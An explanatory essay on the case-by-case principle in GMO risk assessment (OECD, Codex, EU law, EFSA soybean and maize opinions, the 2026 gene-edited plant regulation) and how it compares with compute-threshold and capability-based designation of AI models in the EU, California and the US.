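# The case-by-case principle in GMO risk assessment and the model-by-model review of AI

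## What the case-by-case principle requires and how one organism is assessed

Under the case-by-case principle in biotechnology regulation, regulators assess each proposed use of a genetically modified organism (GMO) separately, against criteria relevant to that proposal, instead of approving or banning GMOs as a group. A GMO is a living thing whose genetic material scientists have altered, by techniques listed in law, in a way that mating or natural recombination would not. Governments have endorsed the principle internationally since 1986, and they now face a similar choice over artificial intelligence. Regulators can examine each new AI model individually, or they can sort models into classes with a compute threshold. An AI model is the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot. Its training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in floating-point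 operations (FLOP), and a compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to the model or its developer.

### Three texts

The phrase "case-by-case" comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy market economies. In 1983 the OECD began work on the safety of recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together in the laboratory. Experts from universities, industry and government drafted its 1986 report, known as the Blue Book. On 16 July 1986 the OECD Council adopted the *Recommendation of the Council concerning Safety Considerations*, which is based on that report. The Recommendation asked member countries to ensure an independent review of potential risks, "on a case-by-case basis", before anyone used an organism containing recombinant DNA in agriculture or the environment.

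A footnote defines case-by-case as an individual review of a proposal against assessment criteria relevant to that proposal. It adds that this does not imply that a national or other authority must review every case, "since various classes of proposals may be excluded".

The case-by-case principle is more permissive than its name suggests. Reviewers assess a proposal, meaning an organism together with its use, and the questions can change with the proposal. A microbe for leaching ore and a soybean for cattle feed need not pass the same tests. The OECD's definition, given in a footnote, also allows class exemptions, so a government can free a class of organisms from official review without breaking the principle. The footnote contains no test for deciding which classes qualify.

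The Recommendation also contains a rule for a whole class of uses. The Council expected the vast majority of industrial applications, such as growing modified microbes in closed tanks, to involve organisms of intrinsically low risk, for which ordinary good practice and minimal containment would be enough. Only higher-risk organisms called for extra measures. The Council treated outdoor uses differently from industrial ones because industry knew physical containment well, whereas methods for assessing risk in agriculture and the environment were less developed. It also thought it too early for general international guidelines on outdoor uses. It saw "no scientific basis for specific legislation" on recombinant DNA organisms and asked countries to start from the oversight they already had.

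Individual review began as a response to limited knowledge. In *Basic framework for risk assessment for transgenic plants developed by the OECD*, Bergmans (2006), writing from the GMO Office of the Dutch public health institute, found that the Blue Book's drafters had postulated the case-by-case approach without really justifying it, though they had argued at length for releasing organisms in stages. One can infer a justification from their account of risk, as Bergmans reports it. Assessors start from the difference between the modified organism and its parent, and the hardest thing to predict is how the organism will interact with an existing ecosystem. Both the difference and the ecosystem vary between proposals, which is a decent reason to assess each proposal separately. The same reasoning implies that assessors have less to examine when the difference is small and the environment is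 familiar.

International principles for food came later, in the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Principles for the Risk Analysis of Foods Derived from Modern Biotechnology* (2003). The Commission is the intergovernmental body that sets international food standards, and its principles cover only safety and nutrition, not environmental, ethical or economic questions. Under paragraph 12, assessors should evaluate safety case by case before a food is marketed, using data good enough to withstand scientific peer review. Under paragraph 11, they compare the food with its conventional counterpart, consider intended and unintended effects, and look for new or altered hazards and for changes in key nutrients that matter to health. Paragraph 13 extends the assessment to all relevant aspects of the food, using evidence from several scientific disciplines.

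The third text is the European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), on the deliberate release of GMOs into the environment. Its introductory recitals 18 and 19 call for common procedures and criteria for case-by-case evaluation, and for an environmental risk assessment before every release. Recital 17 exempts organisms made by certain older techniques with a long safety record. Article 4(3) requires member states, and where appropriate the European Commission, to ensure an accurate case-by-case assessment of the harm that a GMO might do to health or the environment through gene transfer to other organisms, following the method in Annex II.

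Only the directive is binding, and it binds the EU's member states. An OECD Recommendation has no legal force, although the OECD says that practice gives it "great moral force", and the Codex principles are guidance for governments. Under the directive, nobody may release a GMO without the consent of the national authority, which should consent only once it is satisfied that the release will be safe.

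### The six steps of an environmental risk assessment

The company or institute that wants to release the organism carries out the environmental risk assessment, and the authority then checks whether it is adequate. Only the review, not the production of the data, therefore has the independence that the OECD asked for. biosafety.be's *EU regulatory framework*, a guide to the legislation, reports that the Commission updated the technical annexes through Directive 2018/350, building on guidance from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU agency that assesses risks in the food chain.

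The amended Annex II, *Principles for the Environmental Risk Assessment*, first requires an applicant who wants to market a GMO to collect existing information and generate missing data through studies where possible, or explain why no study is possible. Toxicity studies must follow good laboratory practice. The applicant must also submit the raw data electronically, state where possible how large an effect each study could detect, and justify the relevance of any data from outside Europe. The requirements are lighter for an experimental release, and existing data may suffice.

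The assessment depends on the comparator, the familiar organism against which assessors judge the modified one. It must be a non-modified organism with a comparable genetic background, suited to the environment in question, and the applicant must defend the choice. With a comparator, assessors can ask what has changed and whether the change matters, instead of whether the plant is safe, which nobody could answer even for conventional soybean, since many people are allergic to it. The Codex Alimentarius Commission defines the conventional counterpart, its term for the comparator, as an organism with a record of safe use as common food, and a footnote rules out GM foods in that role for the foreseeable future. This prevents a series of modified plants, each compared with the one before, from drifting slowly away from the original.

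For each area of risk the applicant works through six steps. With crop plants there are seven such areas:

- persistence and invasiveness, including gene flow to other plants
- gene transfer to micro-organisms
- effects on the organisms that the trait targets
- effects on other organisms
- changes in farming practice
- effects on soil and nutrient cycles
- human and animal health

Suppose the plant is a maize that makes an insecticidal protein, and the worry is about harmless butterflies.

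The first step is problem formulation. The applicant lists the differences between the maize and its comparator, works out what harm each could cause, and traces how that harm could happen. In this case, pollen could drift onto the plants that caterpillars eat. The applicant also chooses what to protect and measure, such as the size of a butterfly population, and frames testable hypotheses. At this stage nobody may drop a potential harm for being unlikely.

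In the second step, hazard characterisation, the applicant estimates how severe the harm would be if it occurred. In the third, exposure characterisation, the applicant estimates how likely the harm is, given the place and scale of the release. Both estimates should preferably be numerical. An applicant without numbers may use the grades high, moderate, low and negligible, but must explain what each grade means. Assessing severity and likelihood separately prevents a serious harm from being overlooked because it is improbable, or a frightening one from being mistaken for a probable one.

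In the fourth step, risk characterisation, the applicant combines the severity and likelihood of each harm and describes the uncertainty. The annex gives no formula for this, so the applicant has to use judgement when, for example, the severity is high and the likelihood negligible. The authority then decides whether that judgement is sound. In the fifth step, the applicant proposes proportionate measures for any risk that needs managing, such as border rows of ordinary maize to catch the pollen. The sixth step is an overall conclusion on the organism with those measures in place, including the requirements for monitoring it afterwards. New information can reopen the whole assessment.

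Annex II also defines "case by case" to mean that the required information may vary with the type of GMO, its intended use and the environment that will receive it, taking into account GMOs already there. This corresponds to the second half of the OECD's definition, which concerns relevant criteria. It allows a short assessment where there is little to find out.

### From the laboratory to the market

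A related principle, step-by-step release, governs how an organism moves from containment into the environment. In 1986 the OECD described a progression from the laboratory to the growth chamber and greenhouse, then to limited field tests, and finally to large ones. Under EU law, developers may reduce containment and enlarge the release only if evaluation of the earlier steps, for health and the environment, indicates that the next one can be taken. No GMO may be considered for the market without satisfactory field testing in ecosystems that its use could affect. The directive therefore has separate procedures for experimental releases (Part B) and for placing a product on the market (Part C).

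In 1992 the OECD published principles for small field trials, under which researchers isolate the plants so thoroughly that the risk is negligible. Bergmans points out that if such a trial causes no harm, it shows only that the isolation worked. Critics called this a trap, and Bergmans uses the same reasoning to reject the claim that countless uneventful small trials prove GM crops safe. The practical problem comes later, when the developer wants to scale up and finds that nobody has collected the hazard data that the small trials could have supplied.

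Later OECD discussions also treated the stages less rigidly, as a continuum in which the result of the case-by-case analysis at each point determines how large the next step may be. Under this approach, some organisms could skip a stage. Others need smaller steps than the standard sequence provides, so holding them to that sequence would be risky.

### One soybean

In a recent example, EFSA's GMO panel assessed a herbicide-tolerant soybean from Bayer (Casacuberta, Barro and colleagues, 2026, *Assessment of genetically modified soybean MON 94313 (application GMFF‐2022‐6595)*). The company applied to import and process the crop for food and feed, but not to grow it in the EU, so the environmental part of the assessment dealt mainly with spilled seed and processed material. Applications of this kind fall under a separate food and feed regulation, which has its own comparative method.

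Bayer's scientists used a soil bacterium to carry four genes into a soybean variety called A3555. Three of the genes come from bacteria and one from rice, and each lets the plant break down or disable a different herbicide: dicamba, glufosinate, 2,4-D or mesotrione. Sequencing showed a single insert of 10,196 DNA letters. The insertion deleted 40 letters of the soybean's own DNA but interrupted no known gene, and the insert stayed intact over five generations. A database search found no significant resemblance between the four new proteins and known toxins or allergens.

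In 2020 Bayer grew the soybean at eight sites in the United States, with and without the four herbicides, alongside unmodified A3555 and a selection of commercial varieties, 15 in all. Laboratories measured 76 constituents of the seeds and forage, and 67 yielded enough data for statistical analysis. The panel tested whether the GM plant differed from its comparator and whether it fell within the range of ordinary soybeans. On the first test, the unsprayed plants differed from A3555 in 31 of the 67 constituents. On the second, 29 of those 31 were equivalent, or more likely equivalent than not, to the commercial varieties. For the other two, the amino acid methionine and an allergen, the commercial varieties varied too little for the test to work. The panel examined these separately and found no concern. Methionine made up 0.62% of the dry seed, against 0.65% in the comparator. A rule that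 treated any statistical difference as a warning would have flagged all 31 constituents, which is why the range among ordinary varieties matters as much as the comparator.

Bayer pointed out that people already eat rice containing TDO, the protein from the rice gene. The panel did not accept this as a history of safe use because nobody had measured how much TDO the grain contains. In a 28-day study, mice received the purified protein by stomach tube. Four of the 40 animals on the highest dose died, and mice on the middle and high doses had lesions in the lungs and upper airways.

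Bayer's explanation was that the concentrated protein clumps in stomach acid, slows stomach emptying and causes reflux, which the animals then inhale. In the company's laboratory tests, TDO clumped at acidities typical of a mouse's stomach, while the other proteins did not, except for one under the most extreme conditions. A second 28-day study, with the same target doses mixed into the feed, found no adverse effects. The panel judged the explanation plausible and the tube-feeding study irrelevant to the safety of the soybean. The reflux explanation remains an inference. The second study is stronger evidence because people and animals would also consume the protein in food.

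This episode can be read as support for case-by-case assessment, because nothing about herbicide-tolerant soybeans as a class would have predicted dead mice, and the question arose only in the review of an individual application. It can also be read as a false alarm that came from the test method and took extra studies to settle. EFSA declared the application valid in December 2022 and published its opinion in January 2026. The nominal limit is six months, but it is extended whenever the agency or the panel asks for more information.

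The panel concluded that MON 94313 is as safe as its conventional counterpart and the other varieties tested. This conclusion is a scientific opinion, and the Commission and the member states decide whether to authorise MON 94313.

The panel could not at first complete its assessment of MS11, an oilseed rape, because part of the data on the plant's composition was unacceptable. It reached a favourable conclusion, in *Assessment of additional information related to genetically modified oilseed rape MS11*, only after new field trials.

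### What counts as one case

MON 94313 is a transformation event, meaning one particular insertion of DNA into one plant, from which the whole crop line descends. Regulators usually approve individual events. If a second plant received the same four genes at another place in its genome, that would be a separate event, because the insertion could have interrupted a different gene.

The assessment also depends on the species that carries the event. Developers created the event RF3 in the oilseed species *Brassica napus*, and EFSA assessed it there. Breeders later moved RF3 into a related species, *Brassica juncea*, which led to a new application with its own field trials. *Assessment of genetically modified RF3 Canola Quality (CQ) Brassica juncea (application EFSA‐GMO‐NL‐2019‐158)* covers that application.

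Ordinary crossing can also produce a new case. Seed companies routinely breed two or more approved events into one plant, called a stack. Under *Principles for the Environmental Risk Assessment*, an applicant may reuse the assessments of the single events, but must also address whether the inserts remain stable together, how strongly their genes are expressed, and whether their effects add up, reinforce or counteract one another. When Bayer crossed MON 94313 with an older glyphosate-tolerant event, MON 89788, it had to file a new application, although both parents had already passed assessment. *Assessment of genetically modified soybean MON 94313 × MON 89788 (application GMFF‐2023‐17394)* (Casacuberta, Barro and colleagues, 2026) describes a new round of trials at eight sites and a new analysis of 76 constituents.

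In the trials, the stack yielded less than its comparator when grown without the herbicides, and its yield was more likely to fall outside the range of ordinary soybeans than within it. Its seeds also contained more lectins, natural plant proteins that processing largely inactivates. The panel examined both differences and found no safety concern. Although a stack counts as a new case, much of the evidence comes from earlier assessments. The panel relied on its earlier conclusions about the five proteins and did not ask for new animal studies. It also accepted a gap in the evidence, since the company had not supplied protein levels for unsprayed plants of the two parent lines.

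Larger stacks make it necessary to rely on earlier assessments, because the number of combinations grows quickly. A plant with *n* events can give rise to 2ⁿ − *n* − 2 smaller combinations of two or more events, which is ten for four events, 25 for five and 56 for six. Some appear in the harvested grain without deliberate breeding, as the events separate in the next generation, and breeders can produce any of them on purpose. Under Annex II, the applicant must supply experimental data on the combinations that can occur in the offspring or give a scientific reason why the data are not needed.

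Casacuberta, Barro and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of genetically modified maize Bt11 × MIR162 × MON 89034 × NK603*, report how the panel assessed a four-event maize from Syngenta and the ten smaller combinations of its events. The panel had already assessed seven of these combinations. The other three all include both Bt11 and NK603, and Syngenta provided no experimental data on them. The panel considered whether the events might interact and concluded that the three should be as safe as the plants it had already examined. This inference looks reasonable because the only biological interactions the panel foresaw in the full stack were among the insecticidal proteins, inside susceptible insects. NK603 makes none of those proteins, and the panel had already assessed each pairing of the three events that do.

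## How whole classes of organisms were exempted from individual assessment

In 1986 the OECD introduced Good Industrial Large-Scale Practice (GILSP), a rule for low-risk organisms in industry. Under GILSP, factories handle modified microbes and cultured cells with the same minimal controls they would use for the unmodified strain. GILSP relaxes the handling rules without abolishing checks, but it is still an example of a well-argued rule for a whole class of organisms.

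### Low-risk microbes in closed tanks

Member countries applied the idea unevenly at first. The OECD's *Safety Considerations for Biotechnology* (1992) therefore spelled out the criteria, drawing partly on 25 worked examples from member countries. The key principle is that the modified organism should be as safe as the low-risk host it derives from.

The host must be a well-identified organism that causes no disease, carries no harmful viruses or other contaminants, and has a documented record of safe use. It should thrive in the tank and survive poorly outside, for example because it cannot make a nutrient that the factory supplies. Baker's yeast and the laboratory bacterium *E. coli* K-12 qualify. The developer must know the source and function of the inserted DNA, keep it as short as its purpose allows, and make it hard for other microbes to pick up. The inserted DNA must not pass antibiotic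 resistance to microbes that do not acquire such resistance naturally. The finished organism must cause no disease, and it must either be as safe as its host in the factory or survive so briefly outside that it does no damage.

These criteria sufficed because each one rules out a way of causing harm. A microbe can harm people by infecting or poisoning them, and it can harm the environment by escaping and surviving or by passing on its genes. An organism that meets every criterion has few ways left to cause harm, and keeping it in a tank limits them further. The OECD still thought zero risk unrealistic. It also expected someone to check each organism against all the criteria together, so GILSP replaced an open-ended search for risks with a short list of questions. An organism that didn't meet the criteria went to case-by-case evaluation, where assessors might still find it low-risk.

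The OECD added two kinds of organism that could have GILSP status without going through the list: those containing DNA from a single host species only, and those combining DNA from species that already exchange it by known natural processes. The reasoning in both cases is that nature could have produced something similar, but the OECD also required the organism to be non-pathogenic and harmless to the environment.

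### How a product was made, or what it is

A law needs a trigger, the feature that brings a product under its rules, before it can exempt any class of organisms. The trigger can be process-based, meaning it depends on how the developer made the product, or product-based, meaning it depends on the product's characteristics, such as a new trait.

The EU's 2001 directive has a process-based trigger, since it defines a GMO by the techniques used to alter it. Canadian regulators, by contrast, assess "plants with novel traits", whatever method produced them. In the 1990s they reviewed a herbicide-tolerant canola that a seed company had developed with mutation-inducing chemicals rather than gene splicing. The same plant would have needed no GMO assessment in the EU.

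A process-based trigger is easy for developers to apply, because they know which technique they used, but it can subject two identical plants to different rules. It can also be hard to enforce, because no laboratory test can distinguish a gene-edited plant from an ordinarily bred one with the same DNA sequence. A product-based trigger follows the likely source of harm more closely, but regulators have to decide what counts as novel. The OECD leaned towards a product-based approach in 1986, when it saw no scientific case for legislation specific to recombinant DNA.

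### The exemption for older techniques and the 2018 judgment

The directive's process-based trigger would have covered many existing crops. For decades breeders had exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals, which cause random mutations, and then selected the useful plants. But the directive exempts mutagenesis (the deliberate production of mutations), along with one kind of cell fusion, because these older techniques have a long safety record.

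Gene editing raised the question of how far this exemption extended, because it can produce mutations, as mutagenesis does, but at a chosen place in the DNA. The best-known tool, CRISPR-Cas, combines an enzyme that cuts DNA with a molecule that guides the enzyme to a chosen sequence. When the cell repairs the cut, it often makes a small error, and the developer keeps the plants in which the error is useful.

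Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, and other organisations took the question to France's highest administrative court, which referred it to the Court of Justice of the European Union. On 25 July 2018, in Case C-528/16, the Court held that the exemption covers only mutagenesis techniques with a long record of conventional use and safety. Techniques that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001 remained subject to the law. The judgment fits the purpose of the exemption, since a new technique has no long record, but it also had the odd result that a plant with one edited DNA letter needed a full GMO assessment while an irradiated plant with thousands of unknown mutations needed none.

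In 2021 the European Commission concluded that the GMO rules did not suit plants made with some newer techniques, and in 2023 it proposed a separate law for them.

### What Regulation (EU) 2026/1388 exempts

The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products*, adopted on 17 June 2026, covers plants made by targeted mutagenesis, which changes DNA at chosen places, and by cisgenesis, which inserts DNA from the same species or from plants that breeders could cross with it. Animals, fungi and micro-organisms remain under the older law because scientists know less about editing them. Transgenic plants, which carry genes from species that cannot cross with them, also remain under the older law.

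Under the regulation, the technique used to make a plant determines whether the plant is covered at all, and its DNA sequence then largely determines whether it needs a risk assessment. A category 1 new genomic technique (NGT) plant counts as equivalent to a conventionally bred plant and is entirely exempt from GMO law. Every other NGT plant belongs to category 2, stays under GMO law, and needs an individual risk assessment, with data requirements that vary by plant.

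Annex I of the regulation sets these limits for category 1:

- With targeted mutagenesis, each substitution or insertion may involve at most 20 nucleotides, the letters of DNA. A deletion may be of any length. Each protein-coding sequence may contain at most three of these changes, not counting changes in introns (stretches that the cell cuts out before making the protein) or in regulatory DNA.
- With cisgenesis, the developer may insert or substitute continuous sequences of any length from the breeders' gene pool, and may invert or move the plant's own sequences. The change must either leave the plant's genes uninterrupted or produce a combination of sequences that already occurs in that pool.
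- All changes together may not exceed 20 per monoploid genome, which is one basic set of chromosomes.

The 2023 proposal, which *Genome-Editing Products Line up for the Market* reproduces, had a flat limit of 20 changes per plant. The final limit rises with the number of genome copies. On a plain reading, it allows 40 changes in maize (two copies), 80 in the common potato (four) and 120 in bread wheat (six). Annex I has no rule on whether the same edit on every copy counts once or several times. The higher limits allow many more distinct edits if it counts once, but mostly compensate for repetition if it counts each time.

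Tolerance to herbicides or production of a known insecticidal substance disqualifies a plant, however many genetic changes it has. Herbicide-tolerant crops can encourage resistant weeds or heavier spraying, and the European Union acknowledges that this happens regardless of breeding technique. Insecticidal plants can harm pollinators and other useful insects. These exclusions are the only part of the test based on what the plant does, and they cover few plants. *Risques et enjeux socio-économiques liés aux plantes NTG* (2024), a report from ANSES, the French agency for food, environmental and occupational health and safety, lists 121 CRISPR applications in plants that had reached the market or seemed likely to do so soon. Only 5% involved herbicide tolerance. The most common aim was to change the plant's chemical composition, which does not disqualify it.

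Regulators must verify a developer's claim that a plant is exempt. Before a field trial in the EU, the developer sends a national authority the DNA sequence, details of the technique, evidence that the plant meets Annex I, and a declaration that none of the intended traits is on the excluded list. The authority has 30 working days to report, the Commission and other member states have 20 days to object, and the authority then decides within ten working days. If there has been no field trial, EFSA checks the plant before marketing and the Commission decides, and each has 30 working days. Either route takes about three months, compared with the three years between EFSA's acceptance of the MON 94313 application and its opinion. Verification is faster because it involves no risk assessment.

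Verification also happens only once per line. If a breeder crosses two category 1 plants, the offspring keep the status without a new check, whereas a plant that combines two approved GMOs needs a new application. Under the definition, the Annex I limit does not apply to the offspring, so repeated crossing could produce a category 1 plant with more than 20 edits per genome copy.

Plants exempted from GMO law are still subject to other rules. Their seed must be labelled "NGT-1", a public database will list each verified plant, and organic farmers may not use these plants. Ordinary food and seed law still applies, including its emergency powers. Food counts as a novel food, and needs a risk assessment under separate rules, if its composition has changed enough to affect its nutritional value, how it is metabolised or its level of undesirable substances.

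None of the exemptions is in effect yet. According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then, gene-edited plants remain under the existing GMO rules. The Commission still has to adopt the detailed requirements for verification.

### The dispute over the limits

ANSES began examining the 2023 proposal on its own initiative that November. Its *analyse scientifique de l’annexe I de la proposition de règlement* (2023) assesses how far plants that meet the proposal's criteria are equivalent to conventional ones. The agency's English summary, *Plants derived from new genomic techniques* (2023), reports weaknesses in the scientific case for the criteria. ANSES also found that the techniques can alter a plant's biological functions, that the criteria do not account for this, and that nobody could rule out resulting risks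 to health and the environment.

The European Parliament asked EFSA to respond, and the agency's GMO panel did so in *Scientific opinion on the ANSES analysis of Annex I* (Mullins, Bresson and colleagues, 2024). The panel concluded that plants with the permitted kinds and numbers of changes already exist through spontaneous or induced mutation. It estimated that every maize seedling carries 20 to 30 new mutations, and that random mutagenesis raises the number by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. ANSES had objected to allowing deletions of any length because most natural structural changes in the literature span about a thousand DNA letters or fewer. The panel answered with examples of larger deletions and inversions in conventionally bred crops. It called the limit of 20 changes conservative, but described the exact number as a risk management decision, meaning that policymakers chose it.

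The arithmetic mostly supports the panel. The panel gives mutation rates of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁰ per generation, which only make sense as rates per DNA letter. Maize has about 2.3 billion letters, so each seedling would have between 0.23 and 23 new mutations. Rice has about 0.4 billion, which gives between 0.04 and four. Spontaneous mutation therefore does not always reach 20 in a generation. Random mutagenesis does, because even the lowest figure for rice, multiplied by 1,000, is 40. This makes the comparison with irradiated crops, which the EU has long exempted, the stronger one. However, the panel was judging a flat limit of 20, not the 40, 80 or 120 that the final text allows.

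The final text met some of the French agency's objections and left others open.

| Objection from ANSES to the 2023 proposal | Final text |
|---|---|
| It does not define a conventional plant | Still no definition |
| The term "targeted site" is unclear | Annex I no longer uses the term |
| It should exclude intragenesis (inserting rearranged copies of familiar sequences) more clearly | Met by the condition on interrupted genes |
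| It should exclude untargeted cisgenesis more clearly | Annex I no longer requires insertions to be targeted, so random ones appear to qualify |
| The limits should depend on genome size, above all in plants with several genome copies | Partly met: the limit rises with the number of copies but not with their length |
| The criteria ignore changes in biological function | Largely unmet, apart from the two excluded traits and the limit of three changes per coding sequence |

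### Whether similar changes mean similar risks

ANSES and EFSA reached different conclusions, but both accept that the effect of a change cannot be inferred from its size. When ANSES made this point, Mullins and colleagues, writing for EFSA's panel, agreed, added that it is equally true of conventional breeding, and wrote that the criteria "are not meant to define levels of risk". Yet the panel also concluded that category 1 plants resemble conventional ones in potential risk. Because the number of changes cannot support that conclusion by itself, the panel relied on earlier EFSA opinions that had identified no additional hazards from the new techniques.

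The panel's argument works well for accidental changes. CRISPR sometimes cuts in the wrong place. In a review of 82 articles from 2021 to 2023, ANSES found that 28 reported such errors. Among the 837 sequences researchers had examined at the most likely wrong sites, 60 (7%) contained a mutation, usually a short insertion or deletion. A mutagenised plant contains far more random mutations of the same kinds, so exempting it makes alarm about a few unintended edits hard to justify.

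Intended changes are different because the developer chooses them for their effect. *The Potential of NGTs to Overcome Constraints in Plant Breeding* similarly objects that the location of a change matters at least as much as its type and extent. Suppose that one mutagenised plant in a thousand has a disabling mutation in any given gene. If mutations occur independently, one in a million has such mutations in two given genes, and one in 10¹⁸ has them in six. Breeders can combine separate mutations by crossing, but this becomes slow with many genes and very difficult when the genes lie close together. A developer using CRISPR can alter all of them at once. An edited plant may therefore have an ordinary number of changes but in a combination that conventional breeding would almost never produce.

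One of the twelve cases ANSES studied was low-gluten wheat. Gluten proteins come from large families of similar genes, spread across wheat's several genome copies, so a developer has to edit many genes together. ANSES warned that simultaneous editing raises the chance of side effects on other traits, including unexpected changes in composition. A wheat with 60 small edits would have failed the proposal's limit of 20. Lawmakers then related the limit to the number of genome copies, as ANSES had asked, which loosened it for one of the plants that worried the agency. Under the final text, the same wheat could qualify for category 1, provided no coding sequence had more than three edits. The novel food rules might still apply to it, but they cover its safety as food and not its effects in the field.

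The French agency's evidence is also limited. Its literature search found 13 reviews but no original study measuring health or environmental risks from these plants, so the hazards in its case studies are plausible but have not been observed. Its experts also found no new risk where CRISPR reproduced a known trait through one or a few well-described genes. The same shortage of data weakens EFSA's finding of no additional hazard, since few researchers have looked for one.

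The kind and number of changes, then, are good evidence that a plant is no more disrupted than a conventional one, but weak evidence that its new trait is safe, which depends on the particular change. ANSES's *New genomic techniques (NGTs)* describes the agency's proposal for a graduated, case-by-case assessment, with a simpler procedure when an edit reproduces a mutation that already exists in nature or in conventional crops and has no identified risk. ANSES would check whether the particular change, or one very like it, has already arisen without an identified risk, whereas the EU checks only whether changes of that type could have arisen without gene editing. ANSES's approach is closer to GILSP, where the host needs a record of safe use and the developer must know what the inserted DNA does. It would also take more work for each plant and require evidence that regulators have never required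 of a plant bred with radiation.

The regulation lets the Commission amend the limits in Annex I on its own only when scientific knowledge changes about what occurs in nature or conventional breeding. If a category 1 plant proved harmful, authorities could restrict it under food or seed law, but only the EU's lawmakers could tighten the limits for the whole class because of that harm alone. The Commission's first report on how the regulation is working is due between three and seven years after the first plant passes verification or receives consent.

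## How AI rules decide which models are examined

The most common test in AI law is a compute threshold. Like the EU's limit on changes to a gene-edited plant's DNA, it is a numerical cutoff, but it is used to select models for individual assessment rather than to exempt them. In practice, it also exempts every model below the threshold as a class, without anyone having to examine the model first, although lawmakers rarely call this a class exemption.

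### Compute thresholds in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The heaviest duties apply to those "with systemic risk", a class for the most advanced models, whose failure or misuse could harm public health, security or society as a whole. Under Article 51 (as it stood on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page), a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, so compute is evidence of capability rather than the legal test itself.

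According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing-power threshold or learning that it will. Developers allocate computing power before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run starts. The Commission can therefore learn about a model before it exists, which would be impossible with a capability test.

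When a developer notifies the Commission that its model crosses the threshold, it can argue that the model is an exception. The developer bears the burden of proof and would normally submit actual or forecast benchmark results. Safeguards do not count as a reason, because the Commission believes that a well-protected model still poses risks that need ongoing management. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission agrees, the developer must notify it again when the relevant facts change substantially.

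The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Its criteria include the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer may ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

The rule classifies models by a compute threshold, with case-by-case corrections for models on either side of it. The correction is weaker for models below the threshold because, on the Commission's reading, only the compute used in the original training or in a large enough modification currently triggers the duty to notify. An unusually efficient model could therefore belong to the regulated class without its developer having to tell anyone, and the Commission would have to find the model on its own.

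Once a model is in the class, its developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. As with GMOs, the company does the assessment and the authority supervises. But an AI developer does not need the authority's consent before release.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Most of the law's duties apply only if the model's developer also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, which makes it a "large frontier developer" (Carnegie Endowment,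 2025).

Some of these duties apply to the developer as a whole, and others apply to each model it deploys. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and a large developer must include a summary of its risk assessment. If a company that has already trained a frontier model releases another model below the threshold, its developer duties continue, but it does not have to publish a report on the new model.

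SB 53 has no counterpart to Europe's rebuttal or designation, and its threshold is harder to change. The Commission can amend the European threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. In California, legislators dropped the attorney general's rulemaking power from the final bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year but can only recommend changes to the legislature. A year after the law passed, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still listed which companies to cover among the design decisions facing California. It also reported that the law had inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

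### Designation by tested capability

The US federal government has chosen a trigger based on a model's capabilities. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, makes the determination after consulting other officials.

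Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the developer and the government choose together. The public release may come later. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Designation brings no duties, and the order gives the government no power to delay a release.

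The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also mentioned that the administration had required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The government evidently has stronger means of intervening, even where the order leaves action voluntary.

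The White House finalised the framework in August, but only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director did not name those companies (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). By then, a coalition of groups from the left and right had called for its release. Stan (2026) objected in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read the rules while open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview.

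A lawsuit has not ended the secrecy. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents.

In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the NSA director's double role of setting the standard and deciding which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The order's wording is imprecise on this point, since it assigns the "determination" to the director right after describing the threshold and does not separately mention the decision on a particular model. The federation proposed that federally funded research centres, which do not rely on AI developers for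 funding, act as outside assessors while government agencies keep the final decision. It also wanted published criteria for trusted partners.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret. Developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published test, and the questions might reveal which attacks the government fears. These reasons don't justify keeping the procedure or the criteria for trusted partners secret too.

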